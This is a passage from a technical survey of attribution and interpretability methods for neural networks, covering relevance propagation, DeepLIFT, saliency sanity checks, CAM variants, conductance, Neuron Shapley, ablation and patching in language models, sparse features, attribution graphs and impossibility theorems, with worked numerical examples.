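$$m = \frac{\Delta\sigma(z)}{\Delta z}$$

Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do. The contributions add up to the change in the output. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists this property as "summation to delta", and it amounts to completeness.

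With a reference of (0,0,0), the total inside the running example's neuron rises from −1 to 1 and its activation rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule converges to integrated gradients when the change from reference to input is split into many small steps.

Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, for neurons whose inputs have opposing effects. It groups positive and negative changes separately, adds the groups in both possible orders, and averages each group's effect. *ISeeU* (2019) observes that these averages are the groups' Shapley values.

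### Propagation through transformers

These rules were not designed for the products that arise in transformers, the networks behind current language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of signals from other positions. The network computes both the weights and the signals from the input, so it multiplies one input-dependent number by another. Gradient times input counts such a product twice, as it did with $x_1x_2$ earlier.

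In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalization layers as constants during the backward pass. All the relevance then goes to the values they multiply, and none to the computations that produced them. In 2024 Reduwan Achtibat and colleagues proposed an alternative called AttnLRP, which divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors and also passes relevance back through the computation of the attention weights. They reported that its explanations were more faithful than those of earlier methods on language models such as Llama 2 and on image transformers.

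If a transformer computed the running example as a product, with $X_1$ as the attention weight and $X_2$ as the signal, freezing the weight would give (0, 1, 0), and dividing the relevance equally between the two would give (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both attributions add up to the output, but freezing the weight gives $X_1$ no credit for determining whether the signal got through.

### The same function wired differently

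When its inputs are 0 or 1, the running example equals the minimum of $X_1$ and $X_2$. A network can compute this minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. When both features are 1, the hidden neuron in either version outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the output and receives no relevance to pass back. All the relevance therefore goes to the feature connected directly to the output, which is $x_1$ in the first version and $x_2$ in the second.

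| Network, at (1,1,1) | LRP, no share for the bias | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The DeepLIFT scores use a reference of (0,0,0). The Rescale ratio is 0/0 at the silent neuron, so the table is calculated using the usual practice of replacing the ratio with the gradient and taking the ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0.

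These methods violate implementation invariance, and in this case they also leave out part of the mechanism. In the second network, the hidden neuron is inactive only because $X_2$ is 1. If $X_2$ dropped to 0, the neuron would activate and cancel the output. A rule that follows active signals misses features that act by keeping a neuron inactive, so it is a weak defence here to say that the methods describe how a network computes a function rather than the function itself.

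RevealCancel detects this by averaging over the two orders in which the hidden neuron of the second network can receive its inputs, +1 from $X_1$ and −1 from $X_2$. If the +1 comes first, the neuron rises to 1 and then falls back to 0; if the −1 comes first, it stays at 0 throughout. On average, $X_1$ raises the neuron by 0.5 and $X_2$ lowers it by 0.5. The output subtracts the neuron, so $X_1$ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and $X_2$ also scores 0.5.

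Using Shapley values at each neuron does not remove the problem in general. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP applies them layer by layer to save computation, and Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the effect with the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network first computes $x_1x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, the last step assigns half to $x_3$ and half to the product $x_1x_2$, whose half is then split equally, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If it computes $x_2x_3$ first, they are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Both results break symmetry, whereas applying the Shapley formula to the whole function at once gives each feature 1/3.

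### Randomizing the weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues based several tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the cascading test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. In another, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), their similarity measures included the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index.

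Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which resembles the plain gradient but passes only positive signals back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same picture from a random network as from a trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did too. Draelos and Carin say that gradient times input also fails, and attribute this to multiplying by the raw image, whose outlines remain visible whatever the network does.

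That last failure depends on how one measures similarity. Random weights scramble the signs of the scores, so the ranks of signed scores can change completely while a viewer still recognizes the object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that DeepLIFT and all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization. For integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the distance from the baseline, the rank correlation fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

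Leon Sixt and colleagues explained in 2020 why some rules are insensitive to the later layers. A rule that passes back only positive amounts multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Long products of such matrices tend towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in that lower layer. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and a second class with (0, 1). After five layers these are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two classes have almost the same heat map.

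They tested eight families of modified backpropagation on image classifiers, including guided backpropagation and several LRP rules. They randomized the later layers and measured how quickly different relevance vectors converged in direction as they were passed back toward the input. Only DeepLIFT's explanations depended on the parameters of the later layers. The argument does not apply to the signed LRP rule in the worked example, where negative shares can keep the relevance for different classes distinct.

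### Objections to the tests

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome of these checks depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these results to prefer either.

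This result does not refute Sixt and colleagues, because the two networks were trained separately. Their early layers could have learned to detect different things, in which case a map that does not depend on the later layers would still differ between the networks. The result does show that such a map can correctly identify which object mattered.

Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. Randomizing a network from the output downwards leaves its early layers unchanged, and neurons with large activations there will probably still contribute strongly to the output. A correct explanation of the randomized network should therefore somewhat resemble the original explanation, but the test penalizes this resemblance. The test also gives an excellent score to a map of pure noise that is redrawn each time. They concluded that the tests cannot rank methods.

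Researchers still use randomization tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model with built-in heat maps and applies the cascading test to them. After randomization, the maps have low similarity to the originals, and the paper takes this as a sign that the original maps show which parts of the image the model uses. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and noisy or misplaced maps can depend on them too.

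### Activation maps as Shapley values

Other researchers have tried to justify activation maps with axioms instead of tests. Ruigang Fu and colleagues proposed XGrad-CAM in 2020. It keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map but chooses it to satisfy sensitivity and conservation as closely as possible. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives this weight as the average of gradient times activation, divided by the average activation. In the two-location example the weight is 5/3, so the locations get 6.67 and 3.33. These now add up to the score of 10, but the second location still gets positive credit even though it lowers the score.

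Cai treats the locations of a feature layer as players in a cooperative game, where removing a player sets all its activations to zero. Exact Shapley values would require too many runs of the network, so he approximates the network with a formula. If the formula is a linear approximation at the actual activations, each location contributes its gradient times its activation, regardless of which other locations are present. HiResCAM is therefore the Shapley value of a linearized network. Grad-CAM fits the framework only through a separate category for methods that average the gradients, and this category does not justify the averaging.

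Adding curvature to the approximation gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \left(g^k_j - \tfrac{1}{2}(HA)^k_j\right)A^k_j$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the table of second derivatives and $A$ lists all the activations. For the product $a_1a_2$ at (1,1), the linear version gives 1 to each player and the correction removes half, which leaves the exact Shapley values of 0.5. Cai calls this version ShapleyCAM-H. The method he names ShapleyCAM averages the corrected weights over locations, as Grad-CAM does, and so gives up the Shapley interpretation except in the layer before average pooling.

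He compared the methods on 12 networks and all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. His main measure combines how much the network's confidence drops when it is given only the highlighted parts of the image, how stable the map is, and how little of the image the map covers. On the network ResNet-18, ShapleyCAM scored 77.22 out of 100, Grad-CAM 77.10, and a map with random weights 45.36. ShapleyCAM came first on seven of the eight convolutional networks, but on those seven it led Grad-CAM by only 0.06 to 0.15 points. Such small gains are expected because the class scores in these networks are linear in the activations before average pooling, so the only curvature comes from the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

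On image transformers, the results depended on which layer supplied the activations. At an earlier normalization layer of Swin-T, the smallest model, Grad-CAM scored 28.99 and ShapleyCAM 40.63, both below the random map's 46.54. Cai suggests that simple formulas approximate attention poorly.

He also distrusts the measures, since a fake method that highlights almost every pixel equally can score nearly perfectly on three of them. In one of his own checks, which is harder to fool, he asked for an explanation of the class that the network considered least likely, an orchid, in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Methods that apply a ReLU before adding up the feature maps still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM highlighted essentially nothing. Yet he calls agreement with human logic the more reliable standard for now, and by that standard the raters of Draelos and Carin's maps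 would often have chosen the less exact map.

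## The importance of units inside a network

Activation maps and relevance propagation use a network's neurons to score parts of the input. Researchers can also score the neurons themselves to find which parts of a network a prediction relies on. The unit they score may be a single neuron, a filter (the same neuron applied at every location of an image), or a pattern of activation across many neurons.

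### What activates a unit and what depends on it

In the network $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the previous section, the hidden unit outputs 0 at (1,1), but the network's output there would change if the unit's output were nonzero. So what makes a unit active, whether it is active on a given input, and whether the network's output depends on it are separate questions.

Activation maximization answers the first question. For an image network, a program starts with a random picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the unit's activation, until a pattern such as diagonal stripes appears. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so language models need another approach. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), AI agents described neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model wrote text to match the descriptions. That text activated the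 neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) points out that such pictures indicate a unit's function but not its importance. The technique also fails for some units, so an important unit may never be examined.

A unit's activation is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a unit has activation $u = 5$ and feeds only one later neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 8)$. That neuron outputs 0 for any $u$ up to 8, so the unit is strongly active but has no effect on the prediction. Activation also doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the prediction, because a ReLU's output is never negative.

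Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a language model in which two internal units associated with "green" become active on the same word of a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. But when the question asks for the hexadecimal code of green, suppressing that second unit changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

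The same report tests how well descriptions predict such effects. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the units in ten groups of three to five. In each group, only one unit changed the answer to a given prompt, and the test was hard because the units looked similar. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most activated each unit, barely better than guessing. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the output words that each unit promotes and the later units it feeds.

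### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues measure dependence with conductance, which is the part of the integrated gradients score that flows through a chosen unit. For a unit $y$ and an input feature $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

with both slopes taken at the point $x' + t(x - x')$ on the line from the baseline to the input. Adding this up over all input features gives the unit's total conductance:

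$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt$$

A unit's conductance is the sum, along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, of each small change in the unit multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. If all of the input's influence on the output passes through a layer, these products add up across the layer's units to the change in the output. The layer's conductances then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they satisfy completeness.

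Like gradient times input, gradient times activation gives a score of 0 wherever the output has levelled off. It can also overstate a unit's importance. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$ and the unit's activation $y$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.1, gradient times activation gives 1.1, while the output and the conductance are both 0.1.

A simpler idea is to treat the hidden layer as the input and apply integrated gradients from there, but the resulting scores can conflict with those of the network's inputs. Suppose $y_1 = x_1^2$, $y_2 = x_2$ and the output is $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, which equals $x_1x_2$ for positive inputs. At (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. Since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, it should also get 1/2, but a straight path through the hidden layer gives $y_1$ a score of 1/3 and $y_2$ a score of 2/3. Conductance follows the curved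 path that the hidden values take, $(t^2, t)$, and gives 1/2 to each.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that no single path chosen without regard to the earlier layers can always avoid this conflict. They do not prove that conductance is the only method that always avoids it, and they say that uniqueness would require another axiom.

One experiment tested conductance on an image network using four sets of five classes. For each set, a simple classifier was trained on only the highest-scoring filters. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

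| Filters selected by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance finds filters that carry information about the class. But a new classifier can use a filter that the original network ignores, so the test does not show that the network's own answers depend on these filters.

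A hidden unit's conductance depends on the baseline as much as an input's attribution does. In $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1,1), the hidden unit stays at 0 along the path from a baseline of (0,0), so its conductance is 0. From a baseline of (1,0), the unit falls from 1 to 0 while the output rises from 0 to 1, and its conductance equals the whole change in output.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the filters of an image network as players in a cooperative game. The value of a group of filters is the network's accuracy when every other filter's output is fixed at its average over a set of validation images. The Shapley formula then divides the accuracy among the filters. The method accounts for interactions between layers and works for any performance measure, including those without a gradient.

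The formula splits the credit between two filters that do the same job, as it does with duplicated input features, whereas removing one filter at a time would make both appear useless.

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, far too many for an exact calculation. Ghorbani and Zou therefore remove filters in random orders and average the resulting drops in accuracy. They end each run once the network has effectively stopped working, and they keep sampling only the filters whose membership in the top 100 is still uncertain. Each shortcut reduces the work about tenfold.

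A few filters were critical. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 randomly chosen filters had no effect. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to lower accuracy to chance.

Negative scores can identify filters that harm performance. A network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women on a balanced test set. Removing the filters that most reduced accuracy on that set raised this to 81.9% and raised overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised overall accuracy only to 88.7%.

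In another experiment, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack that subtly alters images from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%, and the modified network remained vulnerable to new attacks designed for it.

These comparisons give Neuron Shapley an advantage, because each ranking is tested with the same kind of removal that defines the Shapley scores. They are good evidence about which filters to remove, but weaker evidence about which filters shaped a particular prediction.

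### Choosing a replacement value

Ablating a unit raises the same problem as filling in absent input features, because the result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. The table shows this for the silent unit in $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ when the inputs are independent fair bits. The unit's activation is 1 for one of the four possible input pairs and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.25.

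| Replacement value | Output at (1,1) | Mean squared change over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Value from a random input | 1 (three times in four) or 0 | 0.375 |
| Value the unit would have with $X_2$ flipped | 0 | 0.5 |

At (1,1), the unit appears irrelevant, moderately important or decisive, depending on the replacement. The unit also never takes its mean value, and using the mean at inputs where $x_1 = 0$ produces an output of −0.25, which the intact network never gives.

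In language models, zero is often the most disruptive replacement value. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared running total, so replacing one layer's contribution with zeros can give later layers totals unlike any that occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

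Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, as when setting the hidden unit to 1 at (1,1) makes the network respond as if the input were (1,0). They want to measure only deletion, so they replace the unit's value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over a task. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the chosen one.

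They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using a value from a random input. Since the best constant gives the model no information about the input, the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

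The best constant still depends on how one measures damage. In the small network above, the best constant is the mean, 0.25, for squared error and 0 for absolute error. The method also cannot explain a single prediction, because the best constant for one input is the unit's own activation, which causes no damage. Over a whole task, it gives a score of zero to any component whose activation is the same for every input, however necessary that activation is.

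### Patching and gradients in language models

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value on a second prompt that differs in one respect. A researcher might run a language model on "The parents" and "The parent", copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "are" to "is". The last row of the table above shows a patch of this kind.

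Patching each unit separately takes one run per unit, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. A common approximation multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Given the activations from the other prompt, one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every unit.

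The approximation fails where the slope changes. The running example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$. Between (0,0) and (1,1), $s$ rises from 0 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so the estimate is 0 using the starting slope and 2 using the ending slope. Averaging the slope over several intermediate values, as integrated gradients does, recovers the correct answer of 1 but requires more passes.

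In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a ten-step version of this with a one-pass method called RelP. Like the propagation rules for transformers described earlier, RelP holds attention weights and normalization factors constant during the backward pass and halves the gradient where two signals multiply. They used both methods to find circuits (small sets of units responsible for a behaviour) in Llama 3.1 8B.

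The behaviour was choosing between singular and plural verbs. Let $m$ be the average lead of the correct verb form over the wrong one. The share of this lead that a circuit $C$ recovers is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the lead when every unit outside the circuit takes its mean, $m(M)$ is the lead of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the lead with every unit at its mean. Arora and colleagues call this faithfulness. They also measure how much of the lead remains when they ablate only the circuit, and call that completeness, although it has nothing to do with scores adding up. A perfect circuit recovers everything and leaves nothing behind.

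RelP found circuits of about 200 neurons that came close to both ideals on 40 held-out sentence pairs for each type of sentence. These tests covered one grammatical choice in sentences built from four templates. The recovered share is also an average, so leads that are too large on some sentences can offset leads that are too small on others.

Gradient scores seem most reliable at the top of a ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them by intervention. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. But two variants of the scoring shared 42 of their top 50 neurons and only 356 of their top 1,024.

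### Neurons or sparse features

Many researchers have avoided neurons as units because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a vector of activations $a$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

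$$a = b + \sum_k s_k d_k + e$$

Here $d_k$ is a pattern, $s_k$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part the sum does not reproduce. On any one input, most of the strengths are zero. Researchers call the strengths features, or sparse features to distinguish them from the features of the input, and can ablate, patch and score them as they do neurons. Anthropic's two "green" units are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary that spans several layers.

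The error $e$ is a serious weakness because any part of the behaviour that depends on it has no interpretation. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, a circuit of sparse features could include the error as a unit if the error's score was high enough, so the named features did not necessarily account for all of a high recovered share.

Neurons have no such error because they are the network's own parts. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of sparse features, but only when they measured each neuron's activation directly. Circuits based on the neuron layer's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together, were about 100 times larger.

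In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the Qwen model. Its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%, though the error could have risen more on particular tasks. They also replaced neurons' activations with values simulated from written descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

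In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. Even if he is right, a neuron with one clear job may have no influence on a given prediction.

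### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the units that contributed to one prediction influenced each other. Each node is a neuron or sparse feature with a high enough score, and each connection carries part of the later unit's score back to an earlier one. Arora and colleagues calculate the share that passes from unit $s$ to unit $t$ as

$$\frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t\text{'s activation}}{\text{activation of } t} \times \text{score of } t$$

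This is the proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to selected units instead of whole layers.

They used it to repeat an earlier Anthropic study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons had high scores. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

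The match with Anthropic's groups is striking because that study used a different model and a different kind of unit. But the diagram omits 234 of the 257 neurons. Multiplying activations by as much as −4 can also push them far outside their normal range, which risks spoofing.

Adding connections makes a graph much harder to read. On the verb task, a graph needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the correct verb's lead. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

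Like relevance propagation, graphs built from a single prompt miss units that matter because they are inactive. Comparison with a second prompt can reveal them. For example, the hidden unit in $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ scores 0 when the input (1,1) is considered alone, but 1 when (1,1) is compared with (1,0).

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

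Translating activations into text, instead of scoring units one by one, is one approach that Lindsey considers more tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description has preserved much of the original's information. A close match does not show that the model's output depends on that information, so the researchers check their findings with independent methods. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

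## Whether a score predicts what the model will do

Most attribution methods guarantee a property of the scores, such as completeness, which means that they add up to a particular total. People who use the scores usually want to know about the model, for example whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision or whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measure is completeness, which complete methods pass automatically. Others test whether a score predicts how the model responds to a different input.

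### Three predictions a score might support

A high score could support any of these predictions:

- The output changes if the feature changes slightly.
- The output changes if someone removes the feature.
- The output stays the same if someone fixes the feature, perhaps along with a few others, and varies the rest.

These predictions can disagree. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is 1. If both are 1, removing either feature has no effect, but fixing either one at 1 guarantees the output. In the running example, the model outputs 1 only when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, and it does not use $X_3$, a copy of $X_1$. Setting $X_1$ to 0 at (1,1,1) changes the output, but fixing $X_1$ at 1 does not guarantee it, because $X_2$ could still be 0.

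A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so a tiny change to the input almost never affects it. A gradient of zero predicts this correctly but doesn't show which features the tree uses. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls such gradients uninformative, and adds that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still contain no information beyond the prediction.

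### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods cannot reliably predict the effect of small changes. The theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get in a model consisting of its own function alone.
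- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near the input that the user might ask about, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition.
- The baseline has some probability outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. A black image or one distant training example is enough.

Marginal Shapley values satisfy the first two premises, and so do integrated gradients when the model is smooth enough.

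Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models that rise in a given way. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all those that fall in a given way. For every possible rule,

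$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The same bound holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising".

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The average $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ can depend heavily on the model's behaviour far from $x$, so one can give the score any chosen value by changing the model only far from $x$.

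For example, suppose the feature ranges from 0 to 1 with a uniform baseline, and the input is 0.5. The user asks about values between 0.4 and 0.6. Each model below outputs 0.5 at the input and has a constant slope, which may change to another constant slope at 0.6.

| Slope up to 0.6 | Slope above 0.6 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.4 |
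| −1 | 4 | −0.4 |

Each score in the table is shared by a model that rises at the input and one that falls. A rule that uses only the score must therefore predict "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. For several features, the proof sums one such function per feature, and linearity leaves each feature's score unchanged.

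Narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't help complete methods, because the bend lies outside it. The gradient depends only on the slope at the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that it detects sensitivity perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood. But how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model, because a function can stay flat for half of any neighbourhood and then rise. Its gradient at the input is 0, the same as a constant function's. A guarantee for a class of models therefore needs a limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

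### Trained networks instead of worst cases

Specificity and sensitivity, as defined here, depend on the worst model in the class, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the models $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. This family is too simple for the theorem to cover, but they prove that the score still has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models.

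When $n = 2$, the slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.78. In about 31% of the models, $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, so the score is negative although the output is rising.

The proof assumes that the baseline averages 0, but the printed result omits this condition. With a single baseline of 0.8, the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$ and has the wrong sign for only 2% of the models. So the average-case result shows that failures do not require contrived models, but how often they occur depends on how far the baseline is from the input.

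The experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. To see how the network actually behaved, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points.

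The experiments covered two tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the rule is to answer "raising" when the score exceeds a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature, and the rule uses the score's absolute value. The experiments tested each rule with 40 thresholds.

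Shapley scores and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. No method clearly beat chance on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against complete methods, because gradients failed there too. It also concerns individual pixels, whereas people usually read a heat map by region. The tabular result is closer to what an applicant might ask, and it suggests that a positive Shapley score for income is poor evidence that slightly more income would help. The score may still be right about something else, as in the table of bent lines, where every score correctly gives the difference between the output at 0.5 and the average output.

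Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a well-defined question by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that with about 20,000 runs, there is an over 90% chance of detecting whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

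One of their motivating cases is a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not apply directly, because a trial either uses a criterion or drops it, and the proof requires features with more than a few values. But a score of zero can still be misleading when features are only on or off.

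### Features that guarantee a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge scores by a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

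Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values one could change to alter the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep a prediction or to change it.

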